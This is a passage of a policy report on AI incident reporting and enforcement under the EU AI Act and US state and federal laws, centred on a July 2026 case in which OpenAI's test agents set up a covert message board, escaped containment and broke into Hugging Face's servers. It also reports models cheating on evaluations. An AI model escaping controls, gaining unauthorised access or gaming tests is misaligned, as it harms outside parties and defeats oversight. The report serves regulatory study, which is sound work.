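# Incident reporting, investigation and enforcement powers for AI oversight bodies

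## AI oversight bodies and the path from a report to a sanction

An AI oversight body is a public institution that supervises AI developers or the systems they sell. Some of its work is preventive, such as checking a company's safety plans. The rest begins after an AI system has injured someone, a criminal has misused one, or a model has acted outside the limits its developer set in a way that staff could not promptly stop (loss of control). Someone then has to tell the authorities, who need powers to respond, obtain evidence, establish the cause and make the company correct the problem. The laws that grant these powers are recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California followed with a narrower law in 2025, and two more state laws take effect only in January 2027.

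AI oversight bodies faced their first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) called the break-in the first documented escape of an agent from a test environment into another company's live systems.

### What happened in July 2026

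An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading files. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure the most they could do, and it ran them on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with safeguards that the test version lacked, also took part.

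The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never answered correctly. The agents rarely gave up. They found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, both of which OpenAI had tried to prevent, and then searched other companies' computers for solutions. The unsolved 198 made up 93% of the tasks they discussed on their improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. None of this raised their scores. Most of the agents already had an answer that would pass, but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grading included a further check.

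OpenAI had early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy agent activity took down an internal software service. The security team opened an incident the next day and later rebuilt the service. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or what it meant, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents were online again.

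Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it and disclosed it in a blog post on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that the post described "tens of thousands of automated actions". Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), did not know which model powered it.

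On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's later technical report describes a security alert on 19 July about agents inside OpenAI's own network, with no visible link to Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff found the link the next day, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and they asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

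Accounts of this sequence differ. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the company's own alarm went off a day before the two companies compared evidence. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, but less for judging how the news travelled, because in both accounts Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

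OpenAI also disclosed the events to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

### Five steps from event to remedy

An AI incident can pass through five steps: a report, sorting and response, compelled disclosure, a finding of cause, and a sanction. In practice the steps overlap, and an investigator may still be looking for the cause when a prosecutor files suit.

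Every step toward a sanction depends on someone in government knowing about the incident, so the report comes first. In mid-July, two companies each knew part of what had happened. Hugging Face had discovered a break-in but didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI knew its agents had misbehaved, but not what damage they had done outside the company. The companies connected the two events through private contact, helped by files OpenAI happened to hold that pointed to Hugging Face. A public body that received reports from both might have made the connection sooner, but only if OpenAI had reported what its staff saw in May or early July, when no other company had yet reported any harm.

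Sorting means deciding which reports describe an emergency, and response means containing the danger and warning others at risk. OpenAI and Hugging Face did most of this themselves. According to OpenAI's first public statement (2026), Hugging Face had "already begun containment" when the teams connected. OpenAI stopped the tests, reported that the whole family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, and two days later ended all training and use of the main one. Its update of 28 July mentions four accounts on four other services that the agents had entered with exposed credentials, and the account holders depended on OpenAI to find and warn them.

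An authority can compel a company to provide information when its voluntary account is incomplete, or when nobody can tell whether it is. The authority usually does this through a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine. The AI Office has sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

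OpenAI organised the search for the cause and published its technical report on 26 August, after working with outside lawyers and CrowdStrike, a security company. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the safety of AI models, published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour. METR counted about 700 agents that joined the attack. OpenAI gave both organisations the access they needed, although nothing in the arrangement obliged it to do so.

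The last step is the sanction, which here means a fine, an order to change a practice, the withdrawal of a model from the market or a court judgment. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI for an injunction and civil penalties.

### Who holds the powers

A single body can hold the powers for all five steps, or for one of them.

The EU AI Office comes closest to holding the full set of reporting, investigation and enforcement powers. As a regulator, it applies the EU AI Act to specific companies and can punish them for breaking it. According to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office's powers over general-purpose models allow it to request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask for a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Its fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide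 annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* places these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over the most capable models.

Three things limit the Office's powers in practice. The powers began on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's public disclosure, although the underlying duties had applied to new models for a year. The unit that uses them has 36 people, according to The Next Web. The Office has also said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal technical talks with a company, and to keep its formal powers in reserve.

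The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the EU market, but the model that did most of the damage in July was a research model that was never for sale. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Office has a stronger case than it would if only the research model had been involved, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack.

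The AI Office also shares enforcement with other authorities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out who enforces the rules on prohibited practices and transparency. The Office supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the other systems, except those used by EU institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees. The Commission adds that effective enforcement will depend on member states properly designating and funding their authorities.

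Testing institutes have expertise but cannot compel developers to cooperate. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, examine models by agreement with the developers. OpenAI's statement of 21 July cites tests in which the British institute found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long cyber operations. The institute had therefore measured the relevant ability, but it had no authority to inspect the environment where OpenAI was running its own tests or to order changes to it.

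Under SB 53, California's law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models, which the law defines by the computing power used in training), developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The agency normally handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods. It has experience running emergency responses but little history with AI companies. It cannot fine developers, because only the attorney general can go to court for penalties under SB 53.

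State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforce rules that apply to every business. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. These enforcers do not have to show that an event meets an AI law's definition of an incident, but they usually act after the harm has happened, and they have to persuade a judge.

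Aviation supplies the model for an independent accident investigator. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, states a probable cause and issues recommendations. It cannot fine airlines, and it is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes and enforces the safety rules. This separation lets investigators criticise the regulator as well as the airline, and gives pilots and engineers less reason to withhold information. AI has no established equivalent. METR and Redwood Research did some of the same work on the Hugging Face incident, but as private organisations they had no right to evidence that OpenAI did not want to share.

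### The main laws and bills

In the United States, the duties enacted so far come from state laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened registration for the large developers its law will cover. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

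Two U.S. House bills are before Congress. Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) deals almost entirely with reporting. Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is broader and includes published safety frameworks, audits and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

| Law or bill | Who receives incident reports | Which developers it covers | Status in December 2026 |
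|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Those with the most capable general-purpose models; the law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | Duties apply since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority; AI Office for most systems whose developer also made the model | Those with systems in listed sensitive areas or in regulated products | Main rules start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
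| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois state authorities | Large frontier developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
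| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for large developers | House bill, text of 22 July 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | Those the Secretary designates | House bill, text of 23 June 2026 |

The two federal bills choose which companies to cover in opposite ways. The FRONTIER Act uses numerical thresholds. A "large" developer has trained a frontier model and, in the preceding 36 months, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and must be assessed by an organisation that the Under Secretary has licensed. Companies can work out in advance whether they qualify, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The Under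 Secretary must consider these efficiency gains when reviewing the thresholds but can only raise them, so a dangerous model that was cheap to train could remain outside the Act.

Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Secretary of Commerce would set capability thresholds within 180 days of enactment, then designate the models and developers that meet them. Companies that substantially modify someone else's model could also be covered. Capability thresholds match the danger more closely, but this approach depends heavily on the Secretary, because a company that has not been designated does not have to report.

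The FRONTIER Act also differs from the EU law in how it could apply to an incident like July's. Its definitions depend on training and use rather than sale, so they could cover a model that a company keeps for internal research.

### What the AI Omnibus postponed

During the Hugging Face affair, the European Union postponed its central rules for high-risk AI systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 that entered into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the preamble, the rules were postponed because technical standards and the setting up of national supervisory authorities were behind schedule.

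It is less clear whether the delay covers incident reports. Article 73 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, the Act's term for events that led to one of its listed harms. Before the final text existed, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting as part of the high-risk regime that lawmakers had agreed to delay. The narrower final text postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for every remaining provision that the Omnibus did not postpone, which, read literally, includes Article 73.

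Two other provisions leave Article 73 with almost nothing to apply to until December 2027, although the Omnibus does not delay it by name. Article 6, which determines what counts as a high-risk system, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and so does not apply until the later dates, apart from a paragraph on guidelines. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. Article 111(2) covers nearly every high-risk system on sale today. This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, and a national authority or a court could read them differently.

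The Omnibus added Article 75(1a), under which these reports will go to the AI Office when the Office itself supervises the system. The Office must then promptly pass the information to the national authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is established.

General-purpose models with systemic risk are unaffected, and their developers must already report serious incidents to the AI Office. On this reading, a company whose recruitment software has unlawfully rejected thousands of applicants will not have to report it under Article 73 until the end of 2027.

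## Which events must be reported

In late May 2026, OpenAI staff saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. Whether a developer must report such an event depends on how the law defines a reportable event, and lawmakers have not settled on a definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that proposals for incident reporting systems differed in design and sometimes had conflicting aims. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI.

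Most laws in force define a reportable event by the harm that followed. Two bills before Congress rely more on what a model did or can do, whether or not anyone was harmed. A 2025 proposal would require developers to report any event that undermines a claim in their own safety argument.

### Harm under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is a failure of an AI system, or another incident involving one, that causes one of four results "directly or indirectly". The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists them:

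- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 3 contains 68 definitions, but does not define "incident" on its own. Whether an event must be reported depends on its result, so a malfunction that ends harmlessly is not reportable, however alarming it was.

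The word "indirectly" broadens the reporting duty. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives the Commission's examples, which include a flawed medical analysis and a refused loan. A doctor or a bank makes the final decision in such cases, but the developer may still have to report the incident. For high-risk systems, a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link is enough to require a report, even without proof.

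Other terms in the definition narrow the range of reportable events. Read literally, "irreversible" excludes a blackout that engineers repair within a day. For property damage, the factors in the draft guidance include the significance of what was damaged and whether the damage is permanent, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Infringements of rights count only if they occur on a large scale. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* mentions discriminatory recruitment software and credit scoring that excludes people whose names come from certain regions. One wrongly rejected applicant would probably not be enough. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

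Some deaths will not be reported to an AI oversight body under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Paragraphs 9 and 10, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, require developers of AI medical devices to report only infringements of rights. The same limit applies to developers of systems in listed sensitive areas if other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on them. For example, if an AI diagnostic device contributes to a patient's death, the manufacturer reports it under the rules for medical devices.

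The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the first purpose of reporting as an early warning system, which should help authorities identify harmful patterns "at an early stage". If events must be reported only when they have caused harm, authorities can get a warning before later deaths but not before the first one.

### What the EU code of practice adds

The Article 3 definition also applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds detail for these models. The code is voluntary, and developers sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

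The code's main addition is the serious cybersecurity breach, which BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice key takeaways* lists separately from damage to infrastructure. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives cyberattacks and the theft of model weights as examples. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The code's glossary also covers a model that transfers its own weights out of secure storage. Such a transfer might injure nobody, so this category is the closest the EU rules come to requiring reports of events that cause no harm.

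A developer could still argue that a cybersecurity breach is not a serious incident if it has none of the four results listed in Article 3. That article has no heading for cybersecurity, and according to the same glossary, the Act's definition prevails wherever it conflicts with the code. The AI Office could reply that the theft of weights is serious harm to property.

The code also defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", but signatories have no separate duty to report one. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's reporting template, which includes data on near misses as part of a report about a serious incident. The AI Office would therefore learn about a model's near misses only after a serious incident had occurred.

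### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. Three of the categories require actual harm:

- access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, without authorisation, if death or bodily injury results
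- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.

The fourth category requires no injury. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

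Arnold and Llerena applied this definition to the Hugging Face attack in July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure. The attack injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or just used every available means to solve their tasks. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for evaluations probably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was catastrophic risk, because an intrusion with limited financial damage falls far short of mass injury. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the three state laws arguably did not require a report.

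OpenAI's August report provided some of the missing facts, including the agents' use of the message board. These facts strengthen the argument that the agents subverted controls, but they don't settle whether the agents used deception to do it. They also don't help resolve the question of catastrophic risk.

### Two federal bills that require less harm

The FRONTIER Act keeps California's four categories but removes the injury requirement from two of them. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control. Only the category for harm from a catastrophic risk still requires damage. The deception category keeps all its conditions.

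This is a large change, and much of it depends on the phrase "loss of control", which the bill's definitions section does not define. If it means that staff cannot promptly stop a model, an escape they end in ten minutes is not reportable. If it means any action outside the developer's limits, a company running thousands of agents could have several reportable cases a day. The clause on weights could also cover minor events, such as an employee opening a file without permission.

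The AI Incident Reporting Act goes further and lists seven kinds of reportable activity. Under the first, a developer would have to report signs that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain access that nobody gave it. The bill exempts behaviour that comes solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production.

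The second kind covers theft of weights, credible attempts at theft and signs that a model is trying to copy itself out. The next three concern abilities:

- help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- unprompted speeding up or automation of AI research
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

Each ability must reach a level that could have serious consequences for national security or public safety. A developer that discovers such an ability in a laboratory test would have to report the discovery, even if no attack or accident has taken place.

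Clause (F) covers cases where one of these incidents or harms was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and "was prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. The bill's examples of such circumstances include the actions of a third party and a user who lacked the ability or intent to cause harm. This is narrower than the code's near miss, because it excludes events that the developer's own safeguards stopped. The seventh clause would let the Secretary of Commerce add categories by regulation.

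### Reporting a failed safety claim

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers prepare a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. The case is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. For example, a broad claim about cyberattacks would rest on narrower claims, each supported by test results, such as a comparison of how well beginners find software flaws with and without the model's help. After release, the developer would report "any event which weakens a claim" in the case.

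In Ortega's example, a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a technical user without cyber expertise carry out a certain attack on critical infrastructure. The developer then discovers that someone is using the model as a coach for that attack on an electricity substation. This contradicts the claim, so the developer must report it, even if there is no power outage.

This approach improves on a general near-miss rule because the developer does much of the thinking beforehand. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" listed harms. Ortega argues that staff would struggle to apply this definition in an emergency. If they learned of a plan to use their system to amplify an attack on a water plant, they might have no water or cyber expert available to judge what was plausible.

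Under the proposal, a developer that claims less has less to report, a weakness Ortega acknowledges. A government agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Ortega leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. The proposal covers only publicly released systems, although developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use. Without common minimum claims, one company could have to report an event that its competitor would not.

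### Applying the definitions to two events

The Hugging Face attack tests these definitions, as does a milder, hypothetical case. Suppose an unreleased research model breaks out of its isolated computer during a hacking test and reaches another server inside the developer's network. An alarm sounds and staff end the test within minutes. The model has not hidden its actions, copied its weights or touched any outside system.

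| Definition | Hugging Face attack | Contained escape |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | Arguable: depends on serious harm to property or a large-scale infringement of rights | No: none of the four results |
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not: a near miss at most |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Doubtful: only the deception category could apply | No: no injury or deception |
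| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a loss of control | Unclear: "loss of control" has no definition |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes: the agents circumvented safeguards and gained unauthorised access | Probably, unless the test was designed to provoke an escape |
| Ortega's proposal | Only if it weakened a claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model | Not as proposed; yes if cases covered internal use and claimed that containment would hold |

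The row for the AI Incident Reporting Act assumes that the Secretary had designated the models involved. The July attack might also have met the Act's clause on luck, since Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped the intrusion. For the contained escape, a developer could argue that any hacking test is designed to elicit unauthorised access. The better reading is that such a test is designed to elicit attacks on its practice targets, not on the containment barriers around them.

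Whether the July events would have to be reported under Ortega's proposal depends on how OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.6 Sol was safe to release. If OpenAI had argued that the model could not carry out such attacks, the events badly weakened that argument. If it had argued that safeguards would block them, the events were weaker evidence against it, because OpenAI had reduced those safeguards for the test.

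### Whether the AI Act reaches models in testing

The first two rows of the table also apply only if the AI Act covers the model. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. A model is placed on the market when it is first supplied for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity".

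Zhang Ying's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, sets out the narrow reading. The duties for general-purpose models, including incident reporting, fall on "providers", and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. On this reading, an unreleased research model creates no duty to report, whatever it does.

The Commission has not accepted that. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation, and the Act to be amended if the exemption proves as broad as critics fear.

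The wording makes the Commission's position hard to defend, because a company that runs a model on its own servers does not supply it to anyone else. For AI systems, the Act has a separate concept, "putting into service", which expressly includes supply "for own use in the Union", but Article 3 has no equivalent for models. The Commission could still argue that a company uses a research model commercially when the research improves the products it sells.

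The Act's exemption for research and testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has reached the real world, but Article 3 describes real-world testing as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" to gather data and check compliance. An accidental escape fits that description poorly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, argues instead from the law's purpose. He told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

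The text favours the narrow reading for a research model acting alone, but GPT-5.6 Sol's role in July gives the AI Office a way around that reading. OpenAI might object that it tested a version without the usual safeguards. The code of practice largely rules out that argument because its glossary groups a model's versions together when assessing systemic risk, including those with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations".

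### A test of the EU duty in September 2026

The definitions support Bastians and Herbosch's view that the Hugging Face attack was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be, though there is some doubt about whether the attack was reportable. Under Article 3 alone, someone would have to show that the intrusion caused serious harm to property or infringed rights on a sufficient scale. The code's category for cybersecurity breaches makes it much easier to argue that the attack was reportable.

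The second half is stronger. The attack happened to involve a model already on sale and a real intrusion at an outside company. OpenAI could have relied on the research exemption if the research model had acted alone, and none of the four harms would have occurred if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network.

In September, the Commission confirmed to the news outlet Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which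 its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

The AI Office knew about RubyGems by then and was in contact with OpenAI, but outside researchers had brought the incident to light. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret the duty fairly restrictively, though the AI Office or a court may interpret it differently. Still, OpenAI reported only the one of the three incidents with the clearest damage, as a cautious legal department would do under a definition based on harm.

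### How broad a definition should be

The main argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one would produce too many reports. METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack, had found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", as Arnold and Llerena recount. One model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, an attempt to deceive evaluators is reportable unless the evaluation was designed to elicit it. A test of programming skill is not designed to elicit cheating, so the Act, read literally, would require federal reports of routine test results. A unit as small as the AI Office's could not study that many cases individually.

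The clauses on dangerous abilities have a related problem. OpenAI ran its July test because its models were already good at attacking software. If every leading model has a reportable ability, the reports will simply describe each new release, and surprising reports will be harder to find. Companies also face overlapping duties. A&O Shearman notes that firms in essential sectors such as energy and water already report incidents under another EU law, and that the draft guidance tries to limit "reporting fatigue".

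A narrow definition has a drawback too, because it can leave warning signs unreported, such as those in the weeks before the July attack. What OpenAI's staff saw in late May had caused no known injury or damage, so neither the AI Act nor the state laws would clearly have required a report. The FRONTIER Act might have, depending on the meaning of "loss of control". The AI Incident Reporting Act would have covered an agent that circumvented safeguards to reach the internet, and its seven-day limit would have required a report to the Secretary of Commerce by early June, about a month before the attack. It is unclear whether anyone there would have understood the report's importance, since the leaders of OpenAI's own response in July did not know about the message board.

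Arnold and Llerena make a more basic objection to the state laws. A developer has no duty to report an event until it has determined both that the event involved deception and that it revealed a catastrophic risk, but it can't determine either without investigating. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. They would also include unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or cyber abilities, and failures of safety or security. They would manage the volume by keeping most reports short and using narrow definitions only for more burdensome disclosures. A regulator could later drop categories it had come to understand.

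Older industries limit the volume of reports in another way. They require reports even when no harm occurred, but they name specific events that staff can recognise on the spot. Ortega gives American examples. Laboratories that work with genetically engineered organisms report any escape from containment, even a spill that was never close to making anyone ill. Airlines report in-flight fires. In 2024, a nuclear operator notified its regulator that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

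The laboratory rule translates easily to AI. Developers could be required to report whenever a model reaches a computer or network that they had closed to it. This rule would cover both the agent that reached the internet in May and the contained escape. It would leave out failed attempts and cheating inside a test, which make up a large share of events. Staff could apply it without deciding what the model intended or how many people it might injure. Theft of model weights and criminal misuse would need separate rules.

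Congress could also leave the definition to an agency, but that can take years. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a US law on reporting cyberattacks passed in 2022, left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to define which organisations and incidents it covers. The agency's proposal of April 2024 would have applied to roughly 316,000 organisations. Business groups and members of Congress objected that it was too broad, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, without which the duty to report could not begin. Reporting under the AI Incident Reporting Act could be delayed in the same way, because no company would have to report anything until the Secretary of Commerce had designated the models the Act covers.

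## Developers' reporting duties, deadlines and forms

Once an event meets a legal definition, the developer has to work out when the reporting deadline began, send a first notice and, under some rules, send fuller reports later. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days. Most start only when the developer knows what has happened, so their length matters less than it seems.

### What starts the clock

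Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, sets two reporting deadlines. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer must report an incident "immediately" once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must in any case report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, even if it is still investigating the cause.

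A developer could try to weaken that backstop by arguing that it was not aware of a serious incident until it knew its system was responsible, since a serious incident is by definition one that led to harm. The 15 days would then start only after an investigation had established the system's responsibility. But Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report, which suggests that lawmakers expected companies to report before they had finished investigating.

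If someone has died, the developer must report as soon as it suspects that its system caused the death, and no later than 10 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

The developer's deadline can also start before the developer knows about the incident, because under Article 73 it runs from the day the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital or a bank.

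For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The code of practice does, counting from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. According to act legal's summary of the code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused a death or infrastructure failure is enough to require a report.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The text doesn't mention suspected or likely incidents. A developer may have to investigate before it can tell whether an incident meets the law's definition, so a slow investigation postpones the deadline.

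| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
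| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
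| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (House bill) | Any of its reportable activities | 7 days |

In California, the developer must give the 24-hour notice to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. This does not have to be the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the ordinary reports. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this notice replaces the 15-day report, so a careful developer would file both.

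### From the first notice to the final report

Under Article 73, a developer may send an incomplete first report and complete it later, with no deadline for the complete version. The developer must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before changing the system, even to repair it, in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause.

Under the code of practice, the developer updates the AI Office every four weeks after the first report until it has resolved the incident, then files a final report within 60 days. It can combine several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. It must keep the records for at least five years. The code sets no limit on how long an incident can stay unresolved, so the four-weekly updates are the only regular pressure on a developer whose inquiry has stalled.

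SB 53 requires a single report. A developer that learns more afterwards "may file an amended report" but is not required to. If a developer first attributed an incident to a configuration error and its engineers later found that the model had evaded its controls, California might never receive the correction.

### One event with several due dates

Suppose a large Californian developer sells an agent that manages water treatment plants and runs on the developer's own frontier model. On Monday 6 March 2028, at a plant in an EU country, the agent bypasses a limit the developer set and releases too much of a treatment chemical. A resident dies. The plant's operator sees at once that the agent was responsible, switches it off and restores the supply the next day, but does not tell the developer until Thursday 9 March. Several Californian plants are running the same agent.

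The example is set in 2028 because Article 73 applies to almost nothing before December 2027. It assumes that Congress has passed the AI Incident Reporting Act and that the Secretary of Commerce has designated the model. It also assumes that the New York and federal deadlines run from 9 March too, and that no other EU law already requires an equivalent report from the developer. Deadlines are in calendar days, with no extension for weekends.

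| Report | Clock starts | Due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, emergency notice | 9 March | 10 March |
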